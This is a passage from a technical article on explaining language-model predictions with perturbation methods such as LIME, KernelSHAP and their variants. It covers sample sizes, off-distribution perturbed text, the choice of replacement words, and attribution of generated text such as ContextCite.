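where ν is the bandwidth in the package's cosine kernel. (A second term, with the fifth power of *d*, matters only when *M* is very small.) Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the requirement by more than 500.

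With the constants from the proof, the formula is useless as a practical guide. For 30 distinct words, the default bandwidth, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, it gives around $10^{96}$ masks. An infinitely wide kernel reduces this to about $10^{26}$. For a text of three words, the corresponding figure is about $10^{17}$, although a few hundred masks would be ample for the equally weighted fit to "not bad film".

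This is a very loose upper bound. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that one step in the proof loses a factor of *d*. Fixing that step would reduce the ninth power to the seventh, the power they obtain for the image version of LIME in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021). Their experiments also suggest that long texts are less of a problem than the theorem implies. With 5,000 masks, going from 29 distinct words to 52 made no visible difference to how well the coefficients matched the theory, but with only 50 masks the coefficients varied wildly.

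### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Users often compare LIME's coefficients with Shapley values, which come from game theory and answer a slightly different question. Suppose the words of a text arrive one at a time, in random order, starting from an empty text. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

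The sum runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. In "not bad film", adding "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if "bad" is still absent and by 0.7 if it is already present, so the Shapley value of "not" is the average, 0.3. For "bad" the changes are −0.4 and 0.4, which average 0. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

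These happen to be the coefficients of the equally weighted fit. The two agree when words interact only in pairs, but not in general. Take a model that returns 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise:

| Attribution | Each of the three words | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 3 |
| Linear fit, equal weight on all masks | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| LIME's text package, wide kernel, long text | 0.30 | 0.90 |
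| Shapley value | 0.33 | 1 |

The second and third rows differ only because the package draws the number of deletions first.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes Shapley values with LIME's method, but without a penalty and with a different weight for a mask that keeps *k* of the *d* words:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

This formula gives the most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the words, so it is not a proximity kernel. For a ten-word text, masks that keep one word or nine words each have a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has one-seventieth of that. For the full and the empty text, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. Shapley values therefore always add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two texts.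 Tan, Tian and Li (2023) point out in *GLIME* that LIME's settings often break this property.

KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the model on the full review and the empty one, but it can still be wrong on the masked versions in between. In the example, the surrogate is 0.5 + 0.3 $z_{\text{not}}$, which is wrong by 0.4 whenever only one of "not" and "bad" is present. The equally weighted surrogate was wrong by 0.2 on every version. KernelSHAP also has sampling error when a text is too long to run the model on every mask.

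Shapley values have a strong mathematical justification because they follow from a short list of axioms, but the axioms don't define what it means for a word to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that how to define absence is often the most consequential choice in the method. One option is to replace the absent features with fixed reference values, and another is to average over their likely values given the features that are present. The two options generally give different results unless the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

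### Choosing the number of samples

Several groups have tried to make LIME more reliable. The simplest fix is to keep the surrogate and the kernel and work out how many samples are needed to explain a given prediction. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) does this with a significance test. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether that feature would probably still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample of the same size. If not, it estimates the sample size needed to pass the test, draws more samples and starts again. For example, if the lead is 0.5 standard errors and the test requires 1.64, the sample has to grow by a factor of (1.64/0.5)², or about 11.

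Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features with four in common score 4/6, or 0.67. They explained the same prediction from a random forest for breast cancer 20 times. With 1,000 samples per run, LIME's index averaged 0.61 for the top feature and 0.59 for the top five. S-LIME, which could use up to 10,000 samples, scored 1.0 and 0.85.

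The gap was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, with 600 input values per patient. For two patients, LIME's index for the top feature was 0.37 and 0.31, and S-LIME raised both to 1.0 with a limit of 100,000 samples. A text of several hundred words would have a comparable number of inputs, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test text. Running a large language model 100,000 times to explain one output would take a great deal of computation.

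S-LIME needs an upper limit on the sample size because its test would otherwise keep adding samples when two features are tied, as "bad" and "film" are in the equally weighted example. A stable explanation may still be a poor one. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features might not be suitable for approximating their sepsis network.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, instead put an interval around each coefficient. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the coefficients as unknown and computes how plausible different values are, given the sampled outputs. Its central estimate is the same as LIME's. They also built BayesSHAP, a counterpart for KernelSHAP.

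BayesLIME estimates sampling error separately from misfit. As the number of samples grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, but the estimated error of the surrogate approaches the error that the linear model cannot remove. For "not bad film" with 5,000 samples, BayesLIME would give the coefficient of "bad" a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.01. That interval would be correct about the coefficient, but it wouldn't show that "bad" doesn't matter, since deleting the word from the full review halves the probability.

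BayesLIME also estimates how many more samples a user needs for a chosen precision. It approximates the variance of a coefficient after *N* samples as $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the surrogate and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a mask. In the equally weighted example, $s^2$ is 0.04 and $\bar\pi$ is 1, so this gives 0.16/*N*, the square of the standard error above. A standard error of 0.01 would require 1,600 masks.

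Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the coefficients computed from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, the 95 percent intervals contained those coefficients 91.4 to 97.2 percent of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9 to 98.4 percent of the time for BayesSHAP. These are good results, but they measure agreement with what LIME or KernelSHAP would return with more samples, so they are not evidence that the answer was faithful to the model. The tests used tables and images but no text.

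Even among images of the handwritten digit 4, the number of samples required ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of precision. A single default therefore uses more samples than some inputs need and too few for others. Slack and colleagues also propose running the model on the masks where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the estimate of the surrogate's error settled within a couple of hundred runs of the model with this method, compared with over a thousand with random masks.

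### Sampling near the original

Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to a mismatch between its samples and its kernel. They analyze the image version and assume it keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so most samples lose about half of the image. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the exponential kernel gives such a sample almost no weight, about $10^{-70}$ for an image with 20 patches. A sample missing only one patch gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about two samples in 100,000 are missing one patch or none. Since the weighted errors are so small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

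Their repair, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the sampling by keeping each part independently with the probability *p* from the bandwidth table above and weighting every sample equally. It converges faster than LIME, but to the same coefficients, so the misfit and the dependence on the bandwidth remain. Tan and colleagues prove that it needs exponentially fewer samples, but their proof compares two upper bounds, and such bounds can be loose, as with the text package.

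On 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME's top 20 patches varied with the random seed. The Jaccard index between seeds was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, whereas GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400. LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at bandwidths of 0.25 and 0.5, which is consistent with the penalty having shrunk the coefficients toward zero.

Tan and colleagues report a stability index of 0.952 for GLIME-Binomial at the narrowest bandwidth, 0.25, with just 128 samples. Some of that agreement may reflect how little the samples differed. By the formula in the paper, the method removes any given patch at this bandwidth with a probability of about one in nine million, so nearly every sample would be the intact image.

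GLIME-Binomial was also more stable than LIME in explaining how DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified 100 film reviews, especially with narrow kernels. But the text package's default neighborhood is broad enough that the penalty hardly matters, so people who use the defaults have less to gain from GLIME-Binomial.

Other versions of GLIME do change what the coefficients estimate. GLIME-Gauss adds small random amounts to the input instead of removing parts of it. This keeps the samples close to the original and avoids having to choose a replacement for missing patches. When Tan and colleagues tried six replacements, including plain black and plain white, the explanations often disagreed about the most important patch, with an average index below 0.7 even after more than 2,000 samples. The method has no direct equivalent for words, because no word is a slight change from "bad" in the way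 that a slightly brighter pixel is a slight change from the original. The noise would have to go into the embeddings, which requires white-box access and leads towards gradient-based methods.

### Constraining the surrogate

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) change the problem by putting two requirements on the surrogate in their probabilistic linear explanations. It must reproduce the model's output exactly for the original input, which they call anchoring, and it may use at most *k* non-zero coefficients. KernelSHAP meets the first requirement but not the second, because it generally gives every feature a non-zero value. If only the *k* largest values were kept, the surrogate would no longer match the model's output.

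LIME minimizes the average squared difference between surrogate and model over the neighborhood, which Koriche and colleagues call the fidelity error. They care more about the relevance error, which considers all the perturbed inputs for which the surrogate gives the same value as for the original, and measures how far the model's outputs for them differ from its output for the original. If an explanation has captured what matters, the model should give similar outputs for inputs that have the same surrogate value.

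For the review "not bad film", LIME's equally weighted surrogate uses only "not", so it gives "not film" the same value as the full review, although the model gives 0.4 to "not film" and 0.8 to the full review. Its relevance error is therefore substantial. If the surrogate is instead restricted to "not" and "bad" and required to give 0.8 for the full review, the best fit has coefficients of about 0.43 and 0.13. Only reviews with both words then get the same value as the original, and the model gives 0.8 to all of them, so the relevance error is zero. The overall fit is slightly worse, with an average squared error of 0.053 instead of 0.04.

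Minimizing the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks. It means searching through every possible choice of *k* features and, for each choice, averaging over exponentially many inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even for a computer that could do this kind of counting in a single step. They minimize the fidelity error instead, subject to their two conditions, and show that the relevance error of the result can be at most

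$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$$

times its fidelity error. Here σ measures how tightly the perturbed inputs cluster around the original, so a larger value means a smaller neighborhood, the reverse of LIME's bandwidth. With five coefficients and no clustering at all, the factor is 32. With σ = 2 it is about 1.9, so the guarantee is informative only for fairly local explanations.

They solve the constrained problem in two ways. An exact search finds the best surrogate for the sampled data within seconds on small and medium problems, but on the largest ones it can't confirm that the surrogate it finds is the best. A faster, approximate method repeatedly improves the coefficients and then keeps only *k* of them. In their experiments on classification and regression, both methods had lower relevance error than LIME across different values of *k*, σ and the number of samples. LIME sometimes had lower fidelity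 error, as expected, because it doesn't have to match the model's output for the original input. The errors of the two new methods rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

Koriche and colleagues designed their methods around relevance, which put LIME at a disadvantage on that measure. A low relevance error can show that an explanation has picked out the right words, but it is weak evidence of how much each word contributed. In the example, swapping the two coefficients, so that "bad" gets 0.43 and "not" gets 0.13, would leave the relevance error at zero, because the same reviews would still match the original.

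## Perturbed text unlike ordinary text

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, but these values are averages over texts with many words missing. Language models rarely meet such texts in training. If a model treats them differently from ordinary text, LIME may describe behavior that never occurs in use, and more samples will only describe that behavior more precisely. This argument rests on three premises:

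1. Deleting random words breaks a text's grammar and changes its meaning.
2. A model's behavior on broken text need not match its behavior on fluent text.
3. LIME's fit averages over broken text.

### Testing the premises

Most LIME samples are unlike ordinary text, though not every deletion has this effect. Removing "very" from "The film was very good" still leaves a normal sentence. But LIME deletes about half the words on average, which can leave fragments like "film very".

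Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) provided early evidence for the second premise in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model, which answered questions about a paragraph, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After they cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

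This procedure cut the questions to an average of 2.3 words. People scored 32 on a measure of correct answers when they saw the shortened questions, against 81 when they saw the full ones. Feng and colleagues then trained the model to be uncertain about such remnants, which lengthened the average remnant to 5.0 words without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. The experiment shows that confidence on broken text can be meaningless, but the procedure searched for such cases, and LIME's random deletions would produce fewer of them. The model could also still read the whole paragraph, which may have been enough to guess the answer.

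In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how LIME's samples affect the accuracy of a more modern classifier. They used BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, and adapted it to three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding how two sentences relate, and answering questions about long passages. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long passages |
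|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's random deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one word does little harm, so the off-distribution problem is much smaller for leave-one-out effects than for LIME. But the last row doesn't prove the second premise, because deleting half the words in a text often removes the evidence for its label too, and a human reader would also do worse.

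A better test keeps the lost information constant. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random tokens in several ways. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros than when they used BERT's mask token, a placeholder it saw in training. The same words were missing in both cases, so the gap must come from how the model handles the replacements. Hase et al. also trained new models on texts with tokens removed. On sentence pairs with tokens removed, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the ordinary models, so the remaining words contained a good deal of evidence that the ordinary models did not use.

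A classifier can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones, as *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) also points out.

The third premise is true by construction, but averaging over broken text does not always spoil the ranking of words. Suppose every missing word lowers the output by the same amount *c*, simply because the text looks odd:

$$f(x_z) = h(z) - c\Big(d - \sum_{i} z_i\Big)$$

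Here *h* is what the output would be without this effect, and *d* is the number of distinct words. The extra term is linear in the mask, so an unpenalized fit on all the words adds exactly *c* to every coefficient and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if deleting some words damages the text more than deleting others. Deleting a verb usually does more damage than deleting an adjective, so the verb's coefficient would partly reflect its grammatical role. A narrower kernel would reduce the problem but would also bring the coefficients closer to the leave-one-out effects.

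### An accurate measurement that misleads

Hase and colleagues reject the simplest form of the complaint, that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was odd. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the change in output. A different model that had learned to handle such inputs might have responded differently.

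Their own objection is that the explanation is "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that conveys something other than what people expect it to. For example, they imagine training BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measuring each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Each score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect the scores to show what the model learned from the data.

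A LIME coefficient can correctly measure a model's response to perturbed text and still mislead someone who wants to know how the model processes ordinary text.

### Choosing what replaces a word

Whenever we replace a word, we compare the original text with some other text. Suppose a classifier judges "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" positive, and we want to know how much "superb" contributed.

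| Method | Text after "The plot is dull but the acting is" | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) | What if the review broke off here? |
| Mask token | (placeholder) | What if there were a word here, but the model could not see which? |
| Neutral filler | average | What if the reviewer had found the acting average? |
| Fluent replacement | great | What if the reviewer had chosen another word that fits? |

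The four methods can give four different scores for "superb", and all of them can be correct.

A mask token suits BERT, but most models that generate text never saw one in training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* that a placeholder can badly distort a test of an attribution. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that the attribution ranked highest, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the tokens ranked highest by attention weights beat the random sets 60 percent of the time when they deleted the other tokens, but only 13 percent when they replaced them with either of two placeholders.

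The filler that replaces removed input may also bias the prediction. Ademi and colleagues found that blacking out patches of a portrait pushed a hair-color classifier towards "black".

Fluent replacement has a less obvious weakness. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, had already proposed averaging over possible replacements, weighted by their probability in context, as Shilpika and colleagues do:

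$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, v)$$

Here *v* runs over the vocabulary, including the original word, and $f(x_{-i}, v)$ is the output with *v* in place of word *i*. (Their method compares log-odds, but probabilities make the difficulty easier to see.) If the original word has a probability of 0.98, the original output gets 98 percent of the weight in the average, and the score cannot exceed 0.02, however much the classifier depends on the word. Pham and colleagues give the example of "stepping" in "a good stepping stone", to which BERT assigns a probability of 0.979. The word's score stayed near zero even when they randomized the classifier's last layer. Such cases are common, since BERT predicted the missing word correctly between 49 and 65 percent of the time across their three datasets.

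Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this averaging was better than simply deleting the word. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring words from all the training and test texts, trained a new classifier and measured its accuracy, which should be low if the scores had found the useful words. With 10 percent of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6 percent for deletion scores, 76.2 percent for the averaged scores and 89.2 percent for random removal. When BERT filled the gaps in LIME's samples, however, the explanations did slightly but consistently better on this kind of test, although they matched human highlights slightly less well. This improvement fits the accuracy figures, since LIME's samples are the ones that are seriously damaged.

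The choice of replacement also affects tests of faithfulness. Pham and colleagues compared averaging with three simpler methods on film reviews. Averaging ranked last when the test deleted words and first when the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions, while plain deletion ranked first on the deletion test and last on the replacement test. Attribution methods therefore tend to score better on tests that remove words the same way they do.

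Repeating a test with a second kind of replacement helps show how much the result depends on the first. Basu and Chakraborty repeated their comparison, filling the gaps with random tokens from other texts. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention's success rate against random sets fell from 86 to 43 percent. On long film reviews it rose from 71 to 92 percent, perhaps because deleting most of a long review does more damage than filling it with unrelated words. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the method reversed the conclusion about whether the attribution was better than chance.

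### Training the model on perturbed text

One fix is to keep the perturbations and train the model on similar text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. Deletion-test scores often fell sharply. On one question-answering dataset, the best score from a random search for important tokens fell from 56 points to 32. Much of the original score had apparently come from how easily the model could be pushed to an extreme output on inputs unlike its training data.

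*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and the model's training covered those interventions. Ordinary perturbation methods don't meet the second condition, so they fail this definition however accurate their predictions are.

The drawback is that the explanation then applies to the retrained model. Basu and Chakraborty point out, about a similar method, that someone auditing a model already in use has to explain that model as it is. Retraining a large language model may also be too expensive or, with black-box access, impossible.

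### Fluent samples for LIME

The other repair is to replace LIME's broken samples with fluent ones. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to write the neighboring texts, which can contain words not in the original, and ensure that the samples cover all the classes involved. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *LIME-LLM* that a free paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the linear fit cannot separate their effects on the output.

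LIME-LLM therefore fixes each mask before generating any text. For each mask, the language model writes exactly one text, copying the kept words and filling the gaps according to one of two instructions:

- **Neutral infilling:** choose words that fit the context and preserve the classifier's predicted label.
- **Boundary infilling:** choose words that should push the classifier towards a different label, and avoid synonyms of the important words they replace.

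In the example, neutral infilling might replace "superb" with "great", and boundary infilling might replace it with "terrible". Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes ten texts of each kind, the classifier scores all 20, and a weighted linear fit gives the coefficients. Each text's weight is the average of two measures of its similarity to the original, one based on shared words and the other on sentence embeddings.

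Twenty samples are very few for a text with 20 or more distinct words, because the linear fit has more unknowns than data points and the penalty partly determines the answer. Fluent text also does not always have the effect the instruction was meant to produce. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods and found that language models wrote natural-sounding alternatives that often failed to change the classifier's output.

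Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The classifier had labeled every text correctly, and people had marked the important words. The score below is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings would average 0.5. Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values by deleting groups of words, and integrated gradients is a white-box method.

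| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on all three datasets, but LIME's score on CoLA is strangely low. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to broken samples that provide no signal, but having no signal would give a score of about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.255. Reversing the sign of every LIME coefficient would raise that to 0.745, the highest score on CoLA. LIME may have been explaining the wrong class, because its package explains class 1 by default, which in CoLA means "acceptable", and the test used only unacceptable sentences. Partition SHAP also deletes words but scored 0.544, so deletion alone does not explain LIME's low score.

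LLiMe's score on HateXplain is hard to interpret too, because the method failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 percent of those texts, probably due to safety filters blocking the paraphrases. LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients depends on which model writes the samples. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of Claude, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below integrated gradients, although the classifier was the same. On a second measure, which gives more weight to precision, integrated gradients scored higher on SST-2 and HateXplain even when Claude wrote the samples.

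Agreement with human highlights measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Basu and Chakraborty detected no correlation between this agreement and their own measure of faithfulness in three models, with about 400 sentence pairs each. Testing only correct predictions doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier can reach the right label by relying on the wrong words.

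LIME-LLM may have a built-in advantage on such a test. It preferentially masks words that seem important in advance, such as strong sentiment words, and then relies on a language model's judgment of what would change the label. Both steps bring in a humanlike view of the task. With the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", a language model asked to turn an atheist post into a Christian one would probably rewrite the religious words and leave "Posting" alone. The explanation could then miss the fault that LIME's crude deletions exposed.

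POMELO applies the same idea to images. A generative model alters the whole picture instead of blanking out patches, and the surrogate uses the amount of change in each patch. On portraits, the resulting explanations of hair color overlapped more with human annotations than LIME's did. But in deletion tests, each kind of perturbation did best when the test used the same kind, and Ademi and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about faithfulness from these tests. Their method explains the data along with the model. If every blond person in the training photographs had blue eyes, it would highlight the eyes as well as the hair.

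### Fluent tests for next-token models

Fluent replacements can also test attributions without human highlights. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) did this for Gemma-2b, a small Google model that gives its label as the next token. They masked the 10 percent of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and had a second language model fill the gaps with text meant to change the label. If the label stayed the same, they masked another 10 percent, up to half the text. With a better attribution, fewer tokens should need to be replaced to change the label.

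Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first counted a perturbed text as off-distribution if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original reviews. For a version of Gemma trained to follow general instructions, 20 to 81 percent of texts were off-distribution with deletion, depending on the attribution method, over 90 percent with mask tokens, and only 1 to 11 percent with the second model's replacements. For a version trained specifically on the reviews, the share was below 3 percent for every kind of replacement. They conclude that task-specific training makes a model less sensitive to broken text. It may also make the model's probabilities worse at detecting broken text, in which case the low figures are weaker evidence that the perturbed texts resemble ordinary reviews.

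On reviews, changing the task-trained model's label required changing an average of 35.5 percent of tokens when they were chosen by leave-one-out effects, 44.1 percent when chosen by KernelSHAP, and 44.6 percent when chosen in random order. KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME, was hardly better than chance. Broken samples could be the reason, but so could sampling error or the linear fit. For the instruction-following model on news articles, no method consistently beat random order. A weakness of the test is that the result depends partly on how good the second model is at changing labels.

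### Removal mixed with addition

A fluent replacement takes one word out and puts another in, and the measured effect combines the two. If *r* replaces word *i*, the change in the output is

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}, r) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{-i})}_{\text{removing the word}} + \underbrace{f(x_{-i}) - f(x_{-i}, r)}_{\text{adding the replacement}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the review of the dull plot and superb acting a 0.7 probability of being positive, and deleting "superb" lowers this to 0.4, a drop of 0.3. Replacing "superb" with "great" instead gives 0.65, a drop of only 0.05, while replacing it with "terrible" gives 0.1, a drop of 0.6. The last two drops measure the influence of "superb" relative to the replacement word, not on its own, so an explanation based on fluent replacements should state which words it used.

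One also cannot recover the effect of removal by subtracting the effect of the new word, because this requires $f(x_{-i})$, the output for the text with a word missing. Fluent replacement was meant to avoid this kind of input.

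## Surrogate explanations of generated text

A language model outputs text rather than a number as a classifier does, so to fit a surrogate to it, we first need a number that measures how much each change to the prompt affected the answer. We also have to decide what to remove, since scoring every word of a long document can take thousands of model runs.

### Turning an answer into a number

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an answer into a number. Its framework, MExGen, offers two kinds. The first, target log-probability, is the log-probability of the original answer under the perturbed prompt, averaged over the tokens instead of summed. It takes a single pass to compute. The second lets the model write a new answer to the perturbed prompt and measures how similar it is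 to the original, for instance by comparing embeddings of the two texts.

The log-probability is sensitive to wording. Suppose a prompt contains an article about a bridge and the question of when it opened. The model gives the answer "The bridge opened in 1932" a probability of 0.6. After we delete one sentence from the article, "It opened in 1932" becomes more likely, and the probability of the original wording falls to 0.05. Its log-probability has fallen by about 2.5, so the deleted sentence gets a high score, even though the model would still give the same date.

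A good similarity measure would treat these two answers as nearly identical, but random generation would still add noise. If, after another deletion, the model writes "1932" 70 percent of the time and "1923" the rest of the time, and we score these answers 1 and 0, the true average is 0.7, but a single new answer scores either 1 or 0. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 answers for this one mask. The log-probability has almost no such noise because computing it doesn't require sampling.

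Making the model always choose the most probable token removes the randomness, but it also hides gradual changes. The probability of "1932" could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, also point out that a small perturbation can make the rest of a generated answer very different.

Using the log-probability requires more than pure black-box access, because the service has to return probabilities for an answer the user supplies. Probabilities for the tokens the model generates are not enough, because the model may write a different answer after a perturbation.

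Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available. In deletion tests on news summaries, explanations usually did best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation, but those based on log-probability did well on all three measures. Among the text-only options, BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their BERT embeddings, came closest to the log-probability explanations. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners judged the BERTScore explanations more faithful than the log-probability ones, but such judgments are evidence only of plausibility.

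*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* compares LIME using log-probabilities with LIME using regenerated text. Models wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and LIME scored each fact's influence on one sentence of the biography. To test these scores, the model wrote one new biography from the selected facts and another from the remaining facts. A separate model judged how strongly each new biography implied the original sentence, and the test score was the difference between the two judgments. For Llama 3.1 8B, the test score was 0.149 with log-probabilities and 0.131 with regenerated text. The gap was small, but this version of LIME used up to 1,000 masks per prompt, which averages out much of the noise. The gap could be larger with a few dozen masks.

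### Choosing the units

Most methods for long prompts remove whole sentences or passages. This leaves far fewer units to score and keeps the remaining text grammatical, so it avoids much, but not all, of the damage that random word deletion does. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

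MExGen scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again, because sentence scores cannot show which words in a sentence mattered. The other sentences stay whole. If a passage has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and a fit needs ten runs of the model per unit, scoring all 800 words would take 8,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting the top two into words leaves 78 units (38 sentences and 40 words), which take another 780 runs, for a total of 1,180.

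The first stage may miss relevant text. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone changes little, so the search may never look inside them. It's also unclear how much readers value the extra detail. The practitioners in the MExGen survey showed no significant preference between sentence-level and finer explanations.

### ContextCite

ContextCite is the clearest example of adapting LIME to generated text. It scores how much each sentence of the context, such as a retrieved article, caused the model to generate a particular statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution and distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sentences that support the statement. A sentence that the model misinterprets can cause a false claim without supporting it, and a sentence that supports a claim may have had no effect if the model had already learned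 the fact in training.

The method has five steps:

1. Generate an answer from the full context and choose a statement in it.
2. Keep or remove each sentence of the context at random, with equal probability. This gives a mask.
3. Feed the model the shortened context, the question and the original answer, and read off the probability *p* of the chosen statement given the part of the answer before it.
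4. Convert *p* into a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat this for *n* masks, fit a Lasso to the logits and use its coefficients as the scores.

The logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. For an improbable statement, it is almost the same as the log-probability (−4.60 and −4.61 at *p* = 0.01). But near certainty, if *p* falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability hardly changes while the logit falls by 2.3. A sentence can therefore get a sizeable score for a change that would almost never alter what the model writes.

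With $y_m$ as the logit for mask $v_m$, the fit minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big(y_m - b - w\cdot v_m\big)^2 + 0.01\sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty is mild. With many masks, it shrinks each coefficient by 0.04 and sets a sentence's score to zero if its average effect on the logit is smaller than that.

ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so it weights every mask equally. A sentence's score is roughly its average effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, which can differ from its effect in the full prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the surrogate global because it has to approximate the model for any selection of sentences, not only those close to the original.

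In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the model's logits for random masks against the surrogate's predictions, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of these two sentences being present or absent. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so a linear surrogate described the model well.

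They fitted that surrogate with just 32 masks. Ordinary least squares would need at least 99 to determine 98 coefficients and a constant. The Lasso can manage with fewer because most of the true coefficients are close to zero. If only *k* of *d* sentences matter and their effects add up, the number of masks required grows as

$$k\log d$$

Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences would then raise the requirement by only about 15 percent, if *k* stays the same. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound for LIME grows with the ninth power of *d* but holds for any bounded model, while this result assumes a sparse and nearly linear one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and usually found only a handful of relevant sentences.

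### Predicting unseen masks

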